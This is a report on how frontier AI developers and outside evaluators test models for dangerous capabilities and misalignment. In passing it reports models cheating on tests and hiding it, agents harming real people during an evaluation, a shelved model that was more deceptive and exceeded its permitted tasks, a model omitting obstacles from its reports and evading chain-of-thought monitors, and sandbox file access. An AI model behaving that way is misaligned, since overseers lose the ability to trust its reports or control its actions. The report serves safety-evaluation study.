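# In-House and External Safety Evaluation at Frontier AI Developers

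## What safety evaluations are and who carries them out

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, either through misuse or through its own behaviour. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They generally run these tests during training and again before release. Their own employees do much of the work, and government bodies and independent organisations do some. Companies consider the results when deciding whether and how to release a model, and publish part of them in a system card (also called a model card), a report released with the model.

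A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. One such evaluation is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote to measure how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 summary, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. The same skill is useful in ordinary medical research, so a high score is a warning but far from proof that a model is dangerous. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

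An alignment evaluation tests whether a model deceives, sabotages or pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ran on five frontier models. The institute set them cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when questioned. What matters in such a test is whether the models cheat, not how well they do the tasks. Cheating also distorts capability measurements, because a model that bypasses a task has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure.

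### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluation designers start from a threat model, a plausible path from something an AI model can do to a catastrophe. Developers set out their threat models in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability levels to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The most common threats in them are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Some frameworks add others, such as a model that copies itself across servers and earns money to keep itself running, or one that pretends to agree with its developer while secretly pursuing different goals.

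The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR examined, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, regardless of the company's release plans.

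Evaluators then need tasks that help show whether a model has reached the threshold. Some are question-and-answer tests, in which the model must pick every correct answer from a list or write an answer that a grader marks against a rubric. In others, the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out many steps on a computer. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and evaluators estimate how much it helped. A test can easily measure the wrong thing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, gives the example of a pathogen quiz that may measure general knowledge of microbiology but little of the ability to make a weapon. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which a player hunts for hidden strings in deliberately vulnerable software, may likewise reward puzzle-solving more than real skill in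 attack. Tests must also be hard enough, since a test that every model passes cannot show when models are approaching a threshold.

Once the tasks exist, evaluators use prompting, tools and sometimes further training to try to draw out the model's best performance on them. This is called elicitation. It matters because a threshold concerns what a determined person could get from the model, and a weak attempt will understate that. Refusals can also hide what a model can do, since one that declines to discuss pathogens may know a great deal about them. Evaluators therefore often prefer a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to answer every request. METR (2024) estimated how far modest extra effort could raise the abilities of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It suggested that evaluators add a safety margin to their results, because the developer may improve the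 model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it if they steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's later comparison included an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

Running an evaluation can itself be risky. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests and their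 environments.

Scoring can be mechanical, such as when a program checks whether an agent has retrieved a certain file, or it can depend on a grader's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum warns that results can shift with small changes to a prompt or to the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and that scoring methods can have unnoticed biases. Comparing results with a threshold requires more judgement, because a percentage on a virology test does not translate directly into "meaningful" help for a novice. Most companies define their thresholds in words and weigh several kinds of evidence against them. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

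The developer then decides whether to release the model. The framework requires no extra safeguards if the model stays below the threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for stopping a release, and eight contained conditions for stopping development. The companies write these policies and apply them to themselves, although California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to parts of the process. Frameworks that fix a timetable typically call for evaluations during training, before release and afterwards, so evaluators may test several checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model.

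### In-house teams, government institutes and third-party evaluators

An in-house evaluation is one that the developer's own employees design, run and interpret. The Frontier Model Forum describes both stages, capability tests and safeguard tests, as the work of internal teams, who know the systems and how the company built them. It says that outside assessments complement this work and do not replace it. The Forum is the developers' own association, so it may be biased, but its description fits how the frameworks operate.

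An external evaluator is any body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its tests. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it tests models both before and after launch. It had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to its review of the year. It has no legal power to demand access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had examined them, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute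 can no longer count on access.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025, which Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted as a turn towards innovation. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains, and the office now appears under a new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and its evaluations focus on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical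 weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none.

External evaluators outside government are called third-party evaluators, and there are few of them. One is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and it has long specialised in measuring what agents can do on a computer without help.

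Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people who oversee it. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. It is also setting up a team to build commercial safety products, starting with software that monitors agents.

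SecureBio writes and runs tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill. In one pre-release assessment, it ran four question-and-answer benchmarks on the newer of two checkpoints, which scored higher on the virology test than any model SecureBio had previously tested. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

Outside evaluators sometimes conduct a methodology review, in which they check the developer's testing methods and reasoning without repeating the tests. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its methodology review for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI had made public. That month it also published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Some outside evaluators have also worked temporarily inside a developer, with access to its internal systems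 and staff.

### From 2023 to 2025

Outside evaluation of frontier models is recent. METR began as ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In 2023, Barnes announced in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that ARC was working with OpenAI and Anthropic as a third-party evaluator, focusing on whether a model could acquire resources and evade human oversight by itself. In an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that AI systems would at some point be very dangerous, and that someone ought to check them before then, and certainly before they had access to the internet.

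In the first half of 2023 the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. For example, in research from that year, it built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to tools and gave them twelve tasks. The easiest was about as hard as finding a piece of information in a file system. One of the hardest was a complete phishing attack, for which the agent had to research its target and build a fake website. The team judged that casual users were very unlikely to get these models close to surviving and spreading without human help, at least if they could not train the models further. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than an earlier version, so a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the model that the public receives.

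This early start did not immediately become routine. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who followed the safety practices of AI companies, argued that developers were hardly using external evaluators. As far as he could tell, METR had received no special access since the tests of 2023, although many people in the field assumed it regularly saw models before release. He found one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, Google DeepMind with UK AISI, and he thought the sharing was minimal. He also did not accept red-teaming as a substitute, because in the form he described, several specialists each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, whereas a team of evaluators may spend thousands of hours building its tests. He relied on public information, so he would have missed any confidential arrangements.

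Practice has changed since he described it. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and later that year Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Apollo Research reports that it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Several companies began to include outside tests regularly in their system cards. SecureBio says its work appeared in the system cards or risk frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Such a citation can mean either that SecureBio tested the model or that the developer's employees ran a test SecureBio wrote.

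The difference between in-house and external evaluation matters when comparing how much developers do for safety. A company that employs a large evaluation team and a company that opens its models to outsiders may publish equally long lists of results after very different amounts of effort. A developer's own safety effort could mean the tests its staff build and run, the access and engineering help it gives to others, or everything that appears in the system card. Who can do the testing depends largely on expertise. A developer's staff know their model best and may be better at drawing out its abilities. But knowledge of how to culture a virus, or of classified weapons work, may lie outside the company, and a developer that lacks it needs outsiders for the test itself as well as for a second opinion.

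## How the steps of an evaluation are divided between a developer and outsiders

Few evaluations are wholly in-house or wholly external. An evaluation involves choosing what to test, building the tasks, preparing the model, running the tests, judging the results and writing them up, and a different party can do each step. For example, an outside biologist may write questions that a developer's staff then put to the model, or a developer may run every test itself and ask an outsider whether its conclusions follow from the results. Much of the outside work that system cards mention is part of a mixed evaluation like these.

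### Forms of outside work

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes three forms of external testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint and draws its own conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. The second form is a methodology review, such as the one OpenAI commissioned from METR for gpt-oss. In the third, probing by subject-matter experts, specialists use the model themselves and answer a survey about it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

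These forms differ in who judges the results. An evaluator such as METR interprets its own results, while experts in a probing exercise supply ratings that OpenAI weighs along with its other evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its whole argument from results to conclusions. Robustness means testing a safety claim with different methods that the assessor chooses, or attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, usually to design tests for internal use. OpenAI's independent evaluations fit under robustness, its methodology reviews fit under confirmation, and its expert probing is closest to supplementation.

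Supplementation does little to check the developer. The Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. A biosecurity firm that writes questions for a developer improves the developer's in-house evaluation, even if the system card lists the firm as an external partner.

Having outsiders confirm a developer's evaluation also has limits. An outsider who repeats a test can find mistakes in the original run, but needs a nearly identical model and a full record of the procedure, which are often hard to get. A reviewer of the methodology works from documents and cannot catch faults that appear only when the tests run. A reviewer of the whole argument can find gaps in its logic, but the documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, and the safeguards may behave differently in practice.

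### Three divisions of the work

The table shows who did what in three cases. The column on Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only the tests that Google DeepMind commissioned from outsiders.

| Step | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the methods | OpenAI | Outside testers | Mostly Anthropic |
| Running the tests | OpenAI, with SecureBio for some biology tests | Outside testers | Mostly Anthropic |
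| Checking methods and reasoning | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | None reported | METR |
| Judging the results | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, then METR separately |
| Writing the account | OpenAI; METR described its own review | Google DeepMind | Anthropic wrote the reports, METR the reviews |

#### OpenAI and gpt-oss

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI needed to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further on biology,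 using a web browser and expert data, and on cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises. This training raised many of the biology scores, but the resulting model beat o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, on only one of the company's four in-house biology tests, and by a single point.

OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat this work. It argued that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and skill for such training, so outsiders would contribute more by criticising its methods. This argument is plausible for the training but less persuasive for the later tests, because SecureBio took part in some of them.

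OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists the reviewers as METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside safety expert. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the authors. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider recommendations about elicitation or additional tests if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

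Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so an error in that test might have decided whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and reran the models. It added training data in which o3 had planted errors in published protocols, and introduced a second troubleshooting test that the models could not have seen. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI also updated an old virology test, tried better support software for the cyber agents, and separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability.

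OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers and reported acting on 11, including nine of the twelve the reviewers marked as urgent. METR submitted 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

METR had less success when it asked what would qualify a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it weighs test results, threat models and safeguards together. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements but not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that the fine-tuned model had not reached High. METR's account of the review also needed OpenAI's approval,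 and OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft.

#### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind gave outsiders the steps that OpenAI had kept in-house, but judged the results itself. This account comes from a comparison of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, which drew on the company's technical report and survey answers. Outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for risks involving cybersecurity, autonomous systems, society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose their own methods, which ranged from exploratory attempts to provoke bad behaviour to large automated tests, and gave Google DeepMind their analyses, raw data and materials. The company's staff then rated the severity of the model's outputs, using its capability thresholds and other safety frameworks,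 and wrote the reports.

Having one team rate all the findings makes them comparable, since testers who use different methods may also disagree about what counts as severe. But the company did not name the testers, so readers cannot ask them whether they would have rated the same outputs as more dangerous. Although the testers' freedom to choose methods may have turned up problems that employees would have missed, the public has only the employees' view of how serious those problems were.

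Other developers also keep some control of the write-up. OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in the GPT-5 system card, although METR published its own full report. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own results. The Frontier Model Forum describes replication in the opposite direction, with outsiders repeating the developer's tests.

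#### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic produced most of the evidence, including capability tests, alignment audits and observations of the models in use. METR's task was to decide whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

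METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from August to October. Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft and samples of data from its alignment tests. It also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, so testing and reviewing were divided within the company too. METR then sent a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under test. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to look for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

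A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. That reasoning is weaker evidence if training has pushed the model to make it look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have had difficulty discovering this, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

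An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out misaligned reasoning that never appeared in the chain of thought. METR also lacked access to some evidence. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

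The reviews continued in 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, with access to unredacted text. METR (2026) was more critical of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations.

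Another Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude, the company's own model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but redacted nothing.

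METR had far more to work with when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in a commentary titled *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

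The public wording did not contradict that figure, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to two. METR could see the problem because it had read the private version during a wider assessment inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published account of that assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

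### Tests that developers and outsiders build together

Developers and outsiders build some tests together. OpenAI designed a set of long-form biology questions, with detailed marking rubrics, with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the baseline set by human experts. OpenAI needed Gryphon's knowledge to write the questions and its own training methods to get past the refusals. The fine-tuning also used a separate dataset that OpenAI had created with Gryphon.

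Anthropic has developed virology tasks with SecureBio. An outsider's involvement in such a test can end once the questions are written. The developer can then run the test on each new model, choose which checkpoint to use and interpret the score without consulting the outsider again. This makes it easy to compare successive models and lets specialists contribute knowledge without joining the company.

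SecureBio and OpenAI together ran four of SecureBio's biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on gpt-oss before and after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, when R1 could browse the web. These tests did not cover two newer Chinese models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI's employees had the practical advantage of being able to rerun their own tests, and they added both models to their comparison. This mattered because OpenAI cited the two models as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could already do with public weights.

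### The steps that make a test independent

What the public learns from an evaluation depends less on who runs the tests than on who interprets the results and publishes that interpretation, even when the developer dislikes it. Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their methods and ran the tests, but the public read the company's assessment of their findings. METR ran few of the tests in Anthropic's reports, but it said publicly that one argument was inadequate and that another section understated the pace of research.

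An evaluator can judge a developer's conclusions well only if it has seen enough information. METR's criticism in November 2026 depended on a private document, and its question about the chain of thought on information about training. It also matters who chooses the question. OpenAI set the bounds of the gpt-oss review and withheld its thresholds, so even a reviewer who was right on every technical point could not say whether OpenAI had classified the model correctly.

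An outside reviewer's own tests matter more when the developer's evidence is weak. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026, despite the poor survey, partly because it had tested the model itself. No outsider decided whether to release the model in any of the three cases, and METR's reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 appeared after Anthropic had released those models.

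## The evaluation teams and outside partners of each leading developer

Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, so it matters which employees test it and whether executives must act on the findings. Companies disclose little about either. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked developers to name their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and estimate its full-time technical staff. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all returned the survey, but none gave a headcount. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". The public therefore cannot tell which of the four companies has the largest evaluation team, or whether any of those teams is as large as UK AISI's technical staff of 100 or more.

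### In-house teams

OpenAI gave the fullest answer about its teams. It said that Johannes Heidecke leads Safety Systems and Mia Glaese leads Alignment, and it listed eight subteams and projects. Three deal directly with evaluation: Preparedness (also the name of the company's safety framework), dangerous-capability evaluations, and alignment evaluations. The others include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), oversight, and preventing scheming. Because the list mixes teams with projects, it does not show how many groups test a model before release or whether the same people do several of these jobs.

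Anthropic named four groups, which work on alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red teaming" (probing the newest models for dangerous abilities), and said there were more. It did not mention its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had written the internal critique of its first sabotage report. Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment within Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division, and a separate AI Security Team. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind.

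The tests companies describe in their system cards give a better idea of what their staff can do. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's employees reviewed episodes from the model's training, audited its behaviour, tested whether it could do harmful work undetected, and studied its pilot use inside the company. They also analysed eight pathways by which a misaligned model might cause serious harm. OpenAI took records of coding agents working inside the company and reran parts of them with GPT-5.5 to estimate how that model would behave in the same job. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to measure how much its model could change people's beliefs. It also set the model 15 challenges, four on acting unnoticed and eleven on understanding its own situation. Meta's staff gave their Muse Spark model a full set of attack tools and up to 30 attempts at each hacking task.

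All four companies can evidently build and run long, demanding tests, but such lists of tests are a poor basis for ranking them because they do not show what a team chose to leave out. Some in-house tests also depend on outside work. Google DeepMind used barely modified software from METR to turn its models into agents when it measured their ability to do AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 asks a model to predict the results of biology experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI built this test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics.

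### When a finding holds back a release

The clearest case of an in-house finding that stopped a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but shelved in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. Giving up a planned flagship release is expensive, particularly when rivals release models every few weeks, so the decision is good evidence that alignment tests at OpenAI have a real influence on its release decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

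OpenAI's published thresholds, which concern biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, do not obviously cover this kind of failure. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026, OpenAI put sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) in a separate group of "research categories". Unless OpenAI had changed this by September, its staff held GPT-6.1 Astra to a standard beyond the framework's thresholds. That is to the company's credit, but it means outsiders cannot tell from the framework how badly a model has to behave before OpenAI will shelve it.

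The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the standard harder to guess. OpenAI released it on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed commentary on the system card, reports that on most alignment tests it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from early September. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. These results would fit both a rule that a new model must not behave much worse than the last one and a fixed minimum that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra narrowly met.

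The episode also does not settle who at OpenAI has the final word. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities, but leaders can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power. In September the leaders evidently accepted the result. The evaluators' authority would really be tested if the leaders wanted to release a model and the evaluators did not, but no such case is on record here. Shelving a release also does not stop the company's own staff from using the model. OpenAI told the institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many teams inside the company were already using it.

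In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but still released them, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Anthropic's own staff and executives also decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and their judgement is open to dispute. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not triggered its threshold for automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected that conclusion, citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. He said the general procedure was to collect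 a lot of data and then go by feel, but that it usually led to good decisions. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. Meta states in its framework that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger. The institute was concerned about whether Meta's employees could speak up, because the company actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. This also affects evaluation, because a tester whose warning is ignored has few options besides telling someone outside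 the company.

METR's December 2025 comparison found that all four companies' frameworks included conditions for halting a release and for halting development. By mid-2026, however, the Future of Life Institute judged that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. As a result, an evaluation finding that would once have required a company to pause may now only require it to reconsider.

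### Outside partners

The table lists the identifiable outside testers of recent models, with older models from Google DeepMind and Meta for comparison. The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 draw partly on commentaries and the testers' own reports, and may omit some partners.

| Developer | Model | Outside testers identified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
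| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None named |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Llama 4 | None reported |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio |

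OpenAI has the longest record of working with many testers at once. Nine organisations tested GPT-5 in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, the two government institutes, Microsoft's AI Red Team, Gray Swan and FAR.AI. The last two tried to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by both UK AISI and Apollo Research. UK AISI also assessed how easily an overseer could monitor the model.

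UK AISI also tested the alignment and cyber skills of GPT-6.2 Astra. It ran the cyber tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and published the results two weeks after the release, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Turner quotes the card's description of this evaluation as exploratory, so it probably influenced OpenAI's understanding of the model more than its decision about the biology threshold.

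SecureBio's work on the same model shows that an outside partner can get a model changed without any power over its release. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate biological content filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI changed the model before launch, supplying an updated variant that refused every such request. The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so the weakness in the model itself would have mattered mainly if somebody got past them.

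Anthropic names fewer partners. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Their shared system card includes a METR report on the model's capabilities and a section on UK AISI's tests. UK AISI had earlier examined Opus 4.7 for cyber skills and misaligned behaviour. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and worked inside the company, which few other developers have allowed, so the number of named partners understates Anthropic's openness.

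A developer may also report a finding without naming who made it. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, Anthropic disclosed that "a partner" had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Google DeepMind went furthest in withholding its outside testers' identities with Gemini 2.5 Pro, describing them only as civil society and commercial organisations with relevant expertise. It was more open about Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the Future of Life Institute lists Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Their work covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company told the institute that it checks each tester's independence, including its governance and commercial ties, but it publishes only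 its own summaries of their findings.

That list may already be out of date. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on independent external testing and another on work with other third parties. Gemini 4 Carbon followed two weeks later, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model.

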